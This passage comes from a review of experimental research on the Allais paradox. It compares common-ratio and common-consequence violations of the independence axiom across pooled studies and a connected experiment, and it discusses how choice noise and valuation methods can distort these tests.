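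| Hypothetical prizes ten times as large | +2.5 | +4.4 |
| Real prizes ten times as large | −12.4 | +10.6 |

When the standard errors allow for correlated answers within a country (common ratio) or an article (common consequence), all of these estimates stay significant except the effect of larger real prizes on the common-ratio test.

These estimates compare experiments that also differed in other ways, and researchers didn't assign the features at random. For example, prizes in the millions are always hypothetical. The common-consequence model also explains little of the variation between individuals, with a pseudo-R² of 0.067. Several experiments in the pools changed only one feature, and these give stronger evidence.

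### The scaling factor and the presentation

The scaling factor r has the largest influence on the common-ratio effect. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that lowering r from 0.25, the median in their data, to the 0.01 in Allais's example would raise the share of people who commit the typical violation by about 13 percentage points. Most of these additional people would otherwise have chosen the safer option both times.

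Presentation matters too. In a simple presentation, D is a 20% chance of $4,000. In a compound presentation, it is a 25% chance of playing a lottery that pays $4,000 with probability 80%. In a frequency format, it might be 20 winning tickets out of 100.

An experiment by Leland, Schneider and Wilcox (2019) varied both r and the presentation. People chose between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $40, and then between scaled-down versions of the two. Some designs used a minimal format and others a "transparent" one, which Blavatskyy and colleagues class as a frequency format. Each design had 137 participants. These are the shares who gave each violation:

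| r | Minimal format: typical / reverse | Transparent format: typical / reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18% / 4% | 2% / 4% |
| 0.5 | 26% / 1% | 4% / 5% |
| 0.25 | 39% / 1% | 8% / 4% |
| 0.05 | 64% / 1% | 30% / 5% |

At the three higher values of r, the effect disappeared when the same prizes and probabilities were presented in the transparent format. At r = 0.05 the effect remained, but fewer than half as many people gave the typical violation.

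Other experimenters found the same tendency. Carlin (1992) used the classic common-ratio numbers with hypothetical prizes of $3,000 and $4,000. The typical violation fell from 40% of participants to 22% when he presented the lotteries in compound form. In the basic version of Conlisk's common-consequence experiments, 44% of students made the typical violation and 7% the reverse. In a version that described the gambles in three steps, 11% made the typical violation and 17% the reverse.

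Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that compound and frequency formats make the choices easier, so people make fewer mistakes. The formats may also help people notice and discard what the options have in common. Under either explanation, the tests partly measure how people read the question.

Lowering r also makes random errors more likely in the second choice, which may explain part of the common-ratio effect. But *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) applies a stricter paired-choice test to existing data and still finds the effect "highly prevalent".

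### The chance of the high prize

The two tests differ most in how violations vary with p, the chance of the high prize in lottery B. Blavatskyy and colleagues found no clear relationship between p and the typical violation in the common-ratio test. In the common-consequence test, a low p makes the reverse violation more common.

Their common-consequence model measures this split with the ratio p/(1−p), the slope from A to B in the probability triangle. The ratio is 10 in Allais's problem because B′ moves ten points of probability from the middle prize to the high prize for every one it moves to zero. An even split (p = 0.5) gives a ratio of 1. Each one-unit drop in the ratio adds 1.1 points to the reverse violation, so going from Allais's split to an even one adds about 10 points.

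Of the 38 common-consequence designs with a standard effect, 35 have a p of 0.8 or more. Of the 16 with a reverse effect, 15 have a p between 0.4 and 0.6, and the exception is Conlisk's three-step version. Some reverse effects are large. In Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment, with an even split, 44% of the 70 participants gave the reverse violation and 4% gave the standard one.

Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that people treat similar probabilities as if they were equal. In Allais's second choice, 10% looks much like 11%, so people choose the larger prize. With an even split and r = 0.5, the second choice is between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the high one, and those probabilities are hard to confuse. This would explain why the standard effect disappears at low p, but something else must make so many people choose B′ over A and then C over D.

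### The middle prize

Both effects are more common when the middle prize is close to the high prize. Blavatskyy (2010) varied this gap in a common-ratio experiment with real money. The high prize was $40, with p = 0.75 and r = 1/3. Each design had 93 participants.

| Middle prize | Typical violation | Reverse violation |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | 14 people | 6 people |
| $30 | 9 people | 23 people |
| $25 | 19 people | 32 people |
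| $20 | 12 people | 36 people |
| $15 | 5 people | 31 people |

A sure prize of $35 produces a modest standard effect, and every lower value produces a reverse effect. One reason is that people can show the standard violation only if they take the sure prize in the first choice. Few will take $15 over a 75% chance of $40, and 54 of the 93 people gambled both times.

Nine of the 15 reverse common-ratio effects come from the article that reported this experiment, all in a frequency format, but the reverse common-consequence effects come from many research groups in several countries.

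### Real and hypothetical stakes

Early experimenters mostly used Allais's prizes of millions, which were too large to pay out. Small-stakes experiments with real money appeared at the end of the 1980s and found weaker effects or none. Conlisk's basic version had prizes of $1 million and $5 million. In a pilot with small real prizes, only 4% of 49 people violated independence in the typical direction, and 6% did so in the reverse direction. But the two versions differ in both the size of the prizes and whether people receive them.

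Prize size seems to matter more in the common-consequence test. When Camerer (1989) offered 30 people large hypothetical prizes, 57% made the typical violation and 3% made the reverse one. Among 20 people offered small hypothetical prizes, 30% made the typical violation and 30% made the reverse one.

The evidence on the effect of real payment is less consistent. In a small common-consequence experiment by Burke and colleagues (1996), real payment reduced the typical violation from 8 people in 25 to 2 in 25. In the common-ratio test, it made less difference. Using the classic probabilities and a high prize of $10, DeKay and colleagues (2016) found the typical violation in 53% of people when the money was hypothetical and 48% when it was real. Beattie and Loomes (1997) found 47% and 37% with a high prize of £15, but had only 49 people in each group.

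The regressions are also inconclusive, because larger real prizes are associated with fewer typical violations in the common-ratio data but more in the common-consequence data. Few experimenters can afford large real prizes, and the median high prize in the common-ratio experiments with real money was $34 (in 2010 dollars). Neither estimate is therefore a good guide to how people choose when very large sums of real money are at stake.

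In the pooled common-consequence data, typical violations are about three times as common as reverse ones when prizes are hypothetical, but slightly less common than reverse ones when prizes are real. This difference is partly an effect of p, because 14 of the 16 designs with a reverse effect used real money, and all 14 of those had a p close to 0.5.

### A sample of the Dutch population

Most participants in these experiments were students. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller put Allais's common-consequence problem to a representative sample of the Dutch population, with 1,426 participants, and to 223 students in a laboratory. They used prizes of €1 million and €5 million in one version and €5 and €25 in the other two, one of which paid real money. Blavatskyy and colleagues list the results:

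| | Dutch sample: typical / reverse | Students: typical / reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Millions, hypothetical | 34% / 16% | 29% / 7% |
| Small prizes, hypothetical | 15% / 6% | 5% / 0% |
| Small prizes, real | 19% / 7% | 7% / 1% |

The typical violation was more common than the reverse in all six groups, so the imbalance is not limited to students. Students violated the axiom less often, by about 15 percentage points in each version. In the Dutch sample, violations were more common among people with less education, the unemployed and those on low incomes.

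Reducing the prizes from millions to a few euros cut violations by about half in the general population and by much more among students. Paying real money did not reduce them further. This comparison is better evidence on the effect of stakes than the pooled regressions, because the probabilities and the presentation were the same in all three versions. Pooling can also hide the difference between students and other people. In the common-consequence regression, being a student has almost no effect on the typical violation, perhaps because many of the other non-students were farmers in Uganda, India and Ethiopia who answered problems with an even split.

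This check covers only the common-consequence test. The closest equivalent in the pool for the common-ratio test is a study by Herrmann and colleagues (2017), in which 778 non-students chose between lotteries with prizes in Thai baht. With the classic probabilities and real payment, 37% violated the axiom in the typical direction and 16% in the reverse direction.

### The classic numbers and the rest

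McGranaghan and colleagues combined the two datasets and described every design using the same two parameters, p and r. Of the 143 common-ratio designs, 48 (34%) use Kahneman and Tversky's values of 0.8 and 0.25. Of the 81 common-consequence designs, 34 (42%) use Allais's values of about 0.91 and 0.11.

They then measured the net effect in each design and used a linear regression to relate it to p and r, controlling for the size of the prizes, the middle prize relative to the expected value of B, and whether the stakes were real. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

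| | Common-ratio test | Common-consequence test |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect at the classic p and r | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Net effect at other values | 19.0 | −3.1 |
| Change when r falls by 0.1 | +6.1 | +4.5 |
| Change when p rises by 0.1 | +1.2 (not significant) | +5.1 |

Both effects are smaller in designs that don't use the classic numbers. On average, the common-ratio effect remains, but the common-consequence effect gives way to a slight reverse effect. The effects vary widely within each group of designs. Among common-ratio designs with other values, for example, the standard deviation is 24 points, so many have no effect or a reverse one.

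### Is one effect robust and the other weak?

The pooled data partly support the common view that the common-ratio effect is robust and the common-consequence effect is weak. The standard effect appears in a larger share of common-ratio designs than of common-consequence designs, and the reverse effect appears in a smaller share. The net common-ratio effect is also larger, both at the classic numbers and elsewhere. As early as 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson thought the common-ratio problem deserved the name "paradox" more because it produced more violations.

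The common-ratio effect is absent or reversed in four designs out of ten and can vanish when the experimenter changes the format, so "robust" is too strong a word for it. "Weak" is also misleading for the common-consequence effect, which is often large at Allais's probabilities with large hypothetical prizes and strongly reversed in some designs with p near 0.5. Averaging these opposite results makes the effect look small.

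The raw violation rates for the two tests are not directly comparable, because the two literatures used different parameters. An experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2016), with about 155 students, is in both pools. It adds five standard effects to the common-ratio count, with typical violations of 36% to 46%, and four reverse effects to the common-consequence count, with reverse violations of 39% to 56%. The common-ratio designs had a p of 0.8, while the common-consequence designs had a p between 0.44 and 0.5, so the difference in results may not come from the tests themselves.

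Even the classic problems of Allais and of Kahneman and Tversky are poorly matched. Allais's higher p, lower r and much larger prizes should all favour both the common-ratio and common-consequence effects. His middle prize works against them because it is only a fifth of the high prize, compared with three quarters in Kahneman and Tversky's problems.

A few designs happen to be more closely matched. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999) ran a common-ratio test with p and r both at 0.5, a middle prize of 40% of the high prize, and real money. Ten of their 46 participants gave the typical violation and one gave the reverse. Blavatskyy's 2013 common-consequence experiment used the same p, r and prize ratio, also with real money. Three of its 70 participants gave the typical violation and 31 gave the reverse. This suggests that the two tests give different results at a low p, which would require people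 to violate betweenness. But the groups were small and came from different laboratories, so differences between the participants or the procedures could also explain the results.

Experimenters can remove this doubt by giving connected problems to the same people, but they rarely have. McGranaghan and colleagues found that only 10 of the 48 studies in the combined data included both tests, and only four of those gave both to the same participants at the same p and r.

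## Experiments that give both tests to the same people

To compare the two tests fairly, an experimenter has to give the same people connected problems, so that the tests differ only in whether A is paired with B or B′. Four earlier studies did this, two of them by accident. Burke and colleagues (1996) were comparing real and hypothetical payment, and Loomes and Sugden (1998) were comparing models of choice noise. Chew and Waller (1986) connected the tests on purpose, as did Bateman and Munro (2005), who compared couples' joint decisions with individual ones, but both teams used only a few values of p and r.

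### The design of the connected experiment

In October 2022, McGranaghan and colleagues recruited 2,102 people aged 18 to 31 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They tested 20 combinations of p (0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9) and r (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8). Each participant saw four combinations, one for each value of p. In August, they had registered a plan to recruit 2,100 people, with about 420 for each combination.

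The first stage used price lists to measure participants' indifference values. Each list paired a fixed option, such as A, with a lottery, such as B, whose high prize H rose by $1 from row to row. Participants marked the row where they would switch to the lottery. The middle prize M was p × $30 ($9, $15, $24 or $27), and H ran from M to M + $50. Someone who cared only about expected value would switch at H = $30 in every list.

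Participants valued B, B′ and D in this way for each of their four combinations, and they did some of the valuations twice. The correlation between the two answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.73, which showed how consistently people answered. The repeats also let McGranaghan and colleagues calculate the common-ratio and common-consequence shifts from separate answers. If the same careless answer about D had gone into both shifts, it would have pushed them in the same direction. They also used the repeats to estimate how much of the variation was noise.

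In the second stage, the same people made 24 binary choices between lotteries with the same values of p and r. Everyone received $5. One participant in five also received the outcome of one randomly selected decision, which paid $15.76 on average.

### One connected problem, worked through

At p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, A is $27 for sure and the other four lotteries are:

- B: a 90% chance of H
- B′: a 9% chance of H and a 90% chance of $27
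- C: a 10% chance of $27
- D: a 9% chance of H

On average, participants would give up A for B only if H was at least $40.37, A for B′ only if H was at least $35.60, and C for D only if H was at least $34.09. These averages imply a common-ratio shift of about $6.30, a common-consequence shift of about $1.50 and a mixture shift of about $4.80.

Suppose that someone has exactly these indifference values. Their answers to the binary questions then depend on which high prize the experimenter happens to use:

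| High prize | A or B | A or B′ | C or D | Common-ratio test | Common-consequence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | A | A | C | pass | pass |
| $35 | A | A | D | typical violation | typical violation |
| $38 | A | B′ | D | typical violation | pass |
| $45 | B | B′ | D | pass | pass |

The person's preferences are the same in every row. At $35, the person seems to violate independence equally on both tests, although their common-ratio shift is four times as large as their common-consequence shift.

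### How the shifts depend on p and r

The table shows the average shifts in dollars, with one column for each value of r. Positive numbers indicate the standard effects or a preference for mixtures.

| Value of r: | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-ratio shift, p = 0.3 | 5.68 | 3.48 | 1.99 | −0.85 | 0.61 |
| p = 0.5 | 6.49 | 4.57 | 4.10 | −0.23 | −0.63 |
| p = 0.8 | 6.42 | 3.04 | 6.26 | 0.93 | −1.92 |
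| p = 0.9 | 6.00 | 4.22 | 2.23 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
| Common-consequence shift, p = 0.3 | −10.60 | −5.72 | −5.11 | −7.83 | −2.35 |
| p = 0.5 | −4.81 | −3.65 | −2.70 | −5.22 | −0.80 |
| p = 0.8 | 1.66 | −0.10 | 2.93 | −0.11 | −1.31 |
| p = 0.9 | 1.39 | 3.36 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.46 |
| Mixture shift, p = 0.3 | 11.32 | 10.94 | 7.74 | 6.16 | 1.67 |
| p = 0.5 | 9.15 | 8.74 | 4.85 | 3.45 | 1.82 |
| p = 0.8 | 5.36 | 3.19 | 1.87 | 2.66 | −1.34 |
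| p = 0.9 | 3.98 | 0.54 | −1.26 | 1.76 | −0.50 |

The common-ratio shift is significantly positive in all 12 combinations where r is 0.3 or below, and close to zero in most of the others. In a regression, lowering r by 0.1 raises the shift by about $0.90, while p has no significant effect.

The common-consequence shift depends on p. It is significantly negative in nine of the ten combinations with p at 0.3 or 0.5, so people took more risk when the shared outcome was M than when it was nothing. At higher values of p, the standard effect appears but is small. Even at the combination closest to Allais's (p = 0.9, r = 0.1), it is only $1.39 and just misses statistical significance. Of the 430 people who faced that combination, 170 had a positive shift and 149 a negative one. Allais's prizes were in the millions, though, so his own problem may still produce the effect.

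People mostly liked mixtures. The mixture shift is significantly positive in 15 of the 20 combinations and significantly negative in none. It is largest when p and r are both small and nearly zero around the classic numbers, so researchers who used only those numbers would have missed it.

The average valuations explain these patterns. The value for B stayed between $35 and $42. The value for D rose from $32–$35 at r = 0.1 to $37–$43 at r = 0.8, so people became less willing to gamble on D as its probabilities went up. That removes the common-ratio effect at high r. The value for B′ varied most. At r = 0.1, it fell from about $36 at the two higher values of p to $24.20 at p = 0.3.

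That last number, $24.20, is surprisingly low. At p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, A is $9 for sure, while B′ gives a 90% chance of $9, a 3% chance of H and a 7% chance of nothing. With H at $24.20, the expected value of B′ is $8.83, so the average participant was willing to give up a sure $9 for a gamble worth slightly less. The same people were risk-averse about B, for which they wanted H to be $36.60 rather than the $30 that would give B an expected value of $9.

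### The same people's binary choices

The second stage produced 8,408 pairs of answers for each test, almost as many as in the whole pool of earlier common-consequence experiments. Averaged over all combinations and prizes, the net common-ratio effect was 10 percentage points, the net common-consequence effect was −6 points, and the share of people who took the risky option was 16 points higher when it was B′ than when it was B.

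The choices depend on p and r in much the same way as the valuations. Lowering r by 0.1 adds 3.5 points to the common-ratio effect, and raising p by 0.1 adds 5 points to the common-consequence effect. Unlike in the valuations, raising p by 0.1 also adds 2.3 points to the common-ratio effect. In the pooled data, a lower r went with a larger common-consequence effect, but in this experiment r made no significant difference to it. The association in the pooled data may have come from other differences between the studies.

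Participants' valuations predicted their own later choices well, but people showed the common-ratio effect and the liking for mixtures more often in choices than their valuations implied, and the common-consequence effect less often. Random errors affect choices and valuations differently, and McGranaghan and colleagues picked the prizes for the second stage so that the resulting biases would roughly cancel.

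### Individual patterns and noise

People differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. The most common of the 27 possible patterns combines a positive common-ratio shift, a negative common-consequence shift and a positive mixture shift, which none of the leading theories allows. But it accounts for only 14.6% of the 4,204 observations. Even with p at 0.3 or 0.5 and r at 0.3 or below, where it should be most common judging by the averages, its share is only 21.4%. McGranaghan and colleagues did not preregister any analysis of individual patterns, so they describe this part as exploratory.

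The two standard effects appear together in 21% of observations overall, and in 29% of those near the classic numbers. Another 26% of observations show patterns that would be impossible if the three indifference values were fixed. These patterns can occur only because the researchers calculated each shift from separate, noisy answers.

McGranaghan and colleagues compared each person's first and repeated valuations to separate noise from preference. If the random errors in the two answers are unrelated, the answers can vary together only because people's preferences differ. Their covariance therefore measures the variance of preferences, and the remaining variance is noise. By this measure, preferences explain 61% of the variation in the valuations of B, 58% for B′ and 48% for D.

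The share is much lower for the shifts, at 31% for each of the two tests and 25% for mixtures. This is because subtracting one valuation from the other removes much of the preference variation they have in common, while their noise variances add up. On average, preferences have a variance of 113 for B and 89 for D, with a covariance of 62, so the preference part of the common-ratio shift has a variance of 113 + 89 − 2 × 62 = 78. The noise variances of 72 and 94 add up to 166, so preferences account for 78 out of 244, or about a third. One person's result on one connected problem is therefore weak evidence about that person's preferences, even though the averages are precise.

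These estimates also depend on the assumption that the errors are independent. If someone misreads a price list in the same way both times, the method counts the mistake as a preference.

### The upside potential model

McGranaghan and colleagues propose a new theory to explain the results. They suggest that people divide the outcomes into "winning" ones and the rest, and care about both their total chance of winning and the quality of what they might win. The value of a lottery is

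(sum of q·u(x) over all outcomes) + (total chance of winning) × (sum of q·g(x) over the winning outcomes)

where q is the probability of each outcome x. The first part is ordinary expected utility. In the second part, g measures how attractive each winning prize is. If every positive prize counts as winning and u(0) = 0, the five lotteries are worth:

- A: u(M) + g(M)
- B: p·u(H) + p²·g(H)
- B′: pr·u(H) + (1−r)·u(M) + (pr+1−r)·[pr·g(H) + (1−r)·g(M)]
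- C: r·u(M) + r²·g(M)
- D: pr·u(H) + (pr)²·g(H)

The squared chances of winning produce the common-ratio effect. Scaling the probabilities down by r multiplies the first part of A and B by r, but the second part by r². If u is a straight line, all of the caution in choosing between A and B comes from the second part, so people become less cautious as r falls.

To see how a liking for mixtures arises, take p = 0.5, r = 0.2 and M = $15. The average indifference values for this combination were $38.73 for B, $29.53 for B′ and $33.41 for D. Let u(x) = x, and let g be 30 for a prize of $15, 95 for $30 and 100 for $35. (These values of g are only an illustration.) The lotteries are then worth:

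| High prize | A | B | B′ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 45 | 38.75 | 45.15 | 4.2 | 3.95 |
| $35 | 45 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

At both prizes, the person prefers B′ to A and A to B. Compared with A, B′ offers a chance at a much better prize and only lowers the total chance of winning from 100% to 90%, while B lowers it to 50%. With a $30 prize, the person chooses C over D, so they pass the common-ratio test and commit the reverse common-consequence violation. With a $35 prize, they choose D over C, so they commit the typical common-ratio violation and pass the common-consequence test. Someone with the average indifference values would make the same choices.

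The model allows only seven of the 13 patterns that are possible with fixed preferences. Those seven account for 55% of the raw observations. When McGranaghan and colleagues simulated a population with the estimated noise removed, the share was 81%. They also fitted the model to the 60 average valuations. With a flexible g, it explains 76% of the variation, compared with 25% for cumulative prospect theory with a flexible weighting function. The estimated g is S-shaped, so its slope increases with prize size at first and then decreases for larger prizes.

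But the researchers built the model to fit these data, so the good fit doesn't confirm it. They name several other limits:

- It doesn't define a winning outcome in general. Counting every positive prize makes sense when the alternative is nothing, but not when a lottery pays either $10 or $1,000.
- The function g may depend on the stakes. A $30 prize might seem attractive in this experiment and disappointing in one with prizes ten times as large.
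- People may also pay special attention to losses, which the model leaves out.
- Some experimenters have found a common-ratio effect when the two options in each choice have equal expected values. The model can produce this only if u curves upwards, whereas economists usually assume that it is straight or curves downwards.

New data could test the model's prediction that people become more cautious in the top left of the probability triangle. In *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons*, Berman, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) registered an experiment that will collect valuations and choices across the triangle.

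### Certainty, zero and the liking for B′

The connected results are also hard to reconcile with a fixed attraction to certainty or a fixed dislike of possibly winning nothing. Either preference would put people off B′ even more than B. But at low p and r, people were cautious about B and keen on B′, although B′ is uncertain and can pay nothing. Either preference may still influence some choices, but neither can be the main cause of the pattern across all 20 combinations.

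Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues checked whether random errors could have hidden a preference for certainty in their small-stakes experiment. When they added a zero-averse group to an expected utility model with errors, they estimated that 26% of participants belonged to that group and that the error rate was 7.5% per choice. When they added a certainty group instead, they estimated that no participants belonged to it.

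They also ran Allais's problem with its original hypothetical stakes on 153 people, and added a third choice in which both options had an 89% chance of 8 million. Someone drawn only to certainty would take the safer option only when the shared prize was 1 million, and 7% of participants showed this pattern. Someone averse to winning nothing would take it when the shared prize was 1 million or 8 million, and 20% showed this pattern. If everyone had answered at random, each pattern would have occurred 12.5% of the time.

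When the researchers replaced the shared prize of zero with $1 for another 129 people, the zero-averse pattern fell from 20% to 13%. This suggests that some people react to zero itself, but the drop is only marginally significant, and even 20% isn't far above chance. As in the small-stakes experiment, prospect theory can also explain the zero-averse pattern, though it can't explain a noticeable change when zero becomes $1.

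Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues gave both tests to 198 people, but the problems were not connected. The common-ratio problem had prizes of $30 and $40 with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and the common-consequence problem had prizes of $8 and $10 with Allais's. The versions with a lowest prize of $1 also provided a check for careless answers. Anyone who chose the gamble when it could pay nothing should also have chosen it when its worst prize was $1, because the gamble had improved and the sure amount had not.

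In the common-ratio problem, typical violations were significantly more common than this kind of mistake. In the common-consequence problem, 21% of participants gave the typical violation and 19% made the mistake, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same people showed a reliable effect on only one of the two tests. This could be because the common-consequence problem had smaller prizes, so a wrong answer cost little.

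### Linking the options' payoffs

In most experiments, the options in a choice have separate chances of paying out. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, varied this in both tests with 283 participants in Lausanne, most of them students. In one of their common-consequence problems, the riskier option gives a 33% chance of 25 Swiss francs, a 1% chance of nothing and a 66% chance of a shared prize z. The safer option gives a 34% chance of 24 francs and a 66% chance of z. When the payoffs are independent, a separate roll of the dice settles each option. When they are linked, a single roll settles both:

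| Probability | Riskier option | Safer option |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 25 francs | 24 francs |
| 66% | z | z |
| 1% | nothing | 24 francs |

Linking the payoffs doesn't change the probabilities within either option. Prospect theory values each option separately, so it predicts the same choices in both versions. Salience theory predicts different choices because it assumes that people give extra weight to situations in which the two options pay very different amounts. With independent payoffs and z at zero, the most striking situation is winning 25 francs when the safer option pays nothing, which favours the gamble. When z is 24 francs, the most striking situation is getting nothing when the safer option pays 24, which favours the safer option and produces the typical violation. With linked payoffs, the most striking situation is the last row of the table whatever z is, so the violation should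 disappear. The theory also predicts that linking will remove the common-ratio effect.

Bruhin and his co-authors ran two versions of the common-consequence test. In one, z matched the other prize in the safer option, so that option became a sure amount. In the other, z was slightly lower and nothing was certain. These are the shares of typical and reverse violations:

| | Independent payoffs: typical / reverse | Linked payoffs: typical / reverse |
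|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, with a sure option | 26.7% / 6.0% | 11.0% / 6.1% |
| Common consequence, no sure option | 25.4% / 6.1% | 11.0% / 7.7% |
| Common ratio | 35.0% / 10.2% | 28.0% / 8.5% |

Linking the payoffs cut the net common-consequence effect from 21 to 5 points with a sure option and from 19 to 3 without one. It reduced the net common-ratio effect only from 25 to 20 points, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The common-consequence effect therefore depended heavily on how the two options' outcomes were paired, while most of the common-ratio effect came from something else, such as probability weighting.

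The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because these problems weren't connected either. In the common-ratio problems, the high prize was always half as likely as the middle prize, so p was 0.5. In the common-consequence problems, p was between about 0.63 and 0.97.

The table also shows that both effects can arise without a sure option. The common-consequence effect was almost as large without a sure option as with one. The common-ratio problems had no sure option, and their safer options gave a 70% to 90% chance of the middle prize before scaling.

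Linking made people more consistent by leading more of them to choose the safer option both times. The share taking the risk barely moved in the first choice, where the safer option is a sure amount, going from 17% to 14%, but it fell from 37% to 19% in the second. (A table in the article labels these two choices the other way round, but only this order fits the effects that its text describes.) This pattern fits salience theory better than cancellation, the idea that linking makes the shared outcome easier to see and discard. Discarding the shared outcome turns the first choice into the second, so cancellation would have made people take more risk in the first choice.

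The common-ratio results are hard to reconcile with the upside potential model, because the two options in each choice had equal expected values. For example, people chose between a 90% chance of 30 francs and a 45% chance of 60 francs, and then between a 2% chance of 30 francs and a 1% chance of 60. If u is linear, the first part of the model's formula is the same for both options. The second part favours the 30 francs whenever g(30) is more than a quarter of g(60), however small the probabilities are. The model therefore predicts the same preference both times, but many participants switched. Random errors could account for some of the switching, since the experiment used paired choices.

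Bruhin and colleagues tested whether different people had different reasons for their choices by fitting a statistical model that sorts participants by the theory that describes them best. It put 38% in a prospect theory group, 34% in a salience theory group and 28% in an expected utility group. They then checked the sorting on new tasks, in which people often choose the safer of two lotteries but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the three theories, only salience theory can explain such reversals. The net rate of reversals was 43% in the salience group, 33% in the expected utility group and 26% in the prospect theory group. The ranking supports the sorting, but the reversals in the other two groups show that the labels don't fully describe how people choose. The expected utility group was also the noisiest, with the model predicting only 64% of its choices correctly, so some of its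 members may have answered more randomly.

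## How random choice distorts the two tests

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich make each lottery choice 11 times, with other choices in between. In the choices that made up the two tests, participants picked the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every participant was inconsistent at least once. Expected utility theory doesn't account for such randomness, so testing it on real choices requires an added assumption about the errors. Under some common assumptions, a person who obeys the independence axiom will appear to violate it.

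### An expected-utility maximiser who makes mistakes

For someone whose utility is the square root of the prize, the sure $3,000 in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem (A) has a utility of 54.8. The 80% chance of $4,000 (B) has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6, so A is better by 4.2. When both probabilities are divided by four, C is still better than D, but only by about 1.

Now suppose that the person misjudges these gaps at random. A standard way to model this is

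chance of choosing the safer option = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/s))

where s is the amount of noise. If s is 3, the person chooses A 80% of the time but C only 59% of the time, because a small gap is easier to misjudge. If the two errors are unrelated, they give the typical violation 33% of the time and the reverse violation 12% of the time. A group of such people would show a clear common-ratio effect although nobody in it has preferences that violate the axiom.

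The direction of the bias depends on the high prize. This person is indifferent between A and B when H is $4,687.50. The table shows how often they choose the safer option at other prizes, with the net effects in percentage points:

| High prize | A over B | A over B′ | C over D | Net common-ratio effect | Net common-consequence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,200 | 96% | 69% | 69% | +27 | 0 |
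| $4,000 | 80% | 59% | 59% | +21 | 0 |
| $4,687.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| $5,500 | 18% | 41% | 41% | −23 | 0 |

When the high prize is large enough to make the gamble better, errors lead the person to choose C over D too often, which produces a reverse effect.

The common-consequence test is unaffected because the gap between A and B′ is the same size as the gap between C and D. The person still makes many individual violations, but typical and reverse violations are equally common (24% each when H is $4,000). With this kind of noise, an expected-utility maximiser can therefore show an effect on the common-ratio test and none on the common-consequence test. When H is $4,000, the person also chooses B′ over A more often than B over A, which looks like a mixture preference.

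Graham Loomes warned about this problem in 2005. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) went further in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, concluding that the existing choice experiments provide little information about people's underlying preferences without strong assumptions about noise. In the online appendix to a 2022 draft of that paper, they proved that the change of sign occurs whenever errors have the same general shape in both choices but are larger in one, whether or not they follow the logistic formula.

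The appendix also shows that the distortion can be larger in a group whose members have different preferences. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer A and C, and one third prefer B and D. Everyone chooses correctly between A and B, so 67% choose A. In the scaled-down choice, the people who prefer C are so unsure that they pick at random, while the others all choose D, so 33% choose C. If the noise can affect different people in different choices, the shares choosing A and C can be as far apart as 75% and 25%, even though everyone picks their preferred option at least half the time.

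### Asking for values instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues proposed paired valuations as a solution. If each stated indifference value is the true value plus an error that averages zero, the errors cancel in the average difference between two valuations, even if one is much noisier than the other.

McGranaghan and colleagues used this method in a 2024 experiment with 900 online participants and found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. In most tasks, participants stated the middle prize that would make two options equally good, with p between 0.1 and 0.9 and r at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The direction and size of the shift varied with these parameters, especially r. The same participants also made paired choices, which the researchers used to show that noise can produce the common-ratio effect in people without the preference.

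The same team's connected experiment did find positive shifts at low r. It included r = 0.1, which the 2024 experiment did not, and that value produced the most evidence of a common-ratio preference. The two sets of valuations are consistent with a preference that appears when the scaling is severe, but not with one that holds in all cases.

Valuations can also mislead, because errors that average zero in utility may not average zero in dollars. Suppose the square-root person is asked which sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000. The true answer is $2,560. If they overestimate or underestimate the gamble's utility by 3, with equal probability, they answer $2,873 or $2,265, which averages $2,569. They are then asked which prize, won with probability 25%, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. The true answer is again $2,560. But because the prize is won only a quarter of the time,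 an error of 3 in the gamble's utility shifts the utility of their answer by 12 instead of 3. They answer $3,918 or $1,490, which averages $2,704. The two averages differ by $135, which looks like a common-ratio preference.

McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their appendix. For people who dislike risk, the bias makes a common-ratio preference look stronger in this type of task, so it doesn't explain why the researchers failed to find one. They also used a sign test, which counts how often one valuation is higher than the other and ignores the size of the difference. In the example, each valuation is higher half the time if the errors are independent, so the sign test gives the right answer.

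Echenique and Tserenjigmid make a broader objection. They prove that, when p is above 0.5, expected-utility maximisers can produce any pair of average valuations if they are risk-averse enough and have suitable errors. Expected-utility maximisers can also produce any result on the sign test if their errors are correlated in the right way.

The proof is correct, but its extreme cases are far from what happens in real experiments. With p = 0.8, a high prize of $30 and square-root utility, the true valuation is $19.20, and symmetric errors can raise the average to almost $38.40. But to get near that average, the person has to alternate between valuing the gamble at almost nothing and at almost $76.80, even though it pays at most $30. If their answers can't exceed $30, symmetric errors can raise the average only to $20.40.

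### The weak and strong choice tests

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep paired choices and change the criterion for a violation. They distinguish two tests:

- The **weak test** requires people to choose A over B exactly as often as they choose C over D.
- The **strong test** requires only that the same side has the majority. People should choose A at least half the time if and only if they choose C at least half the time.

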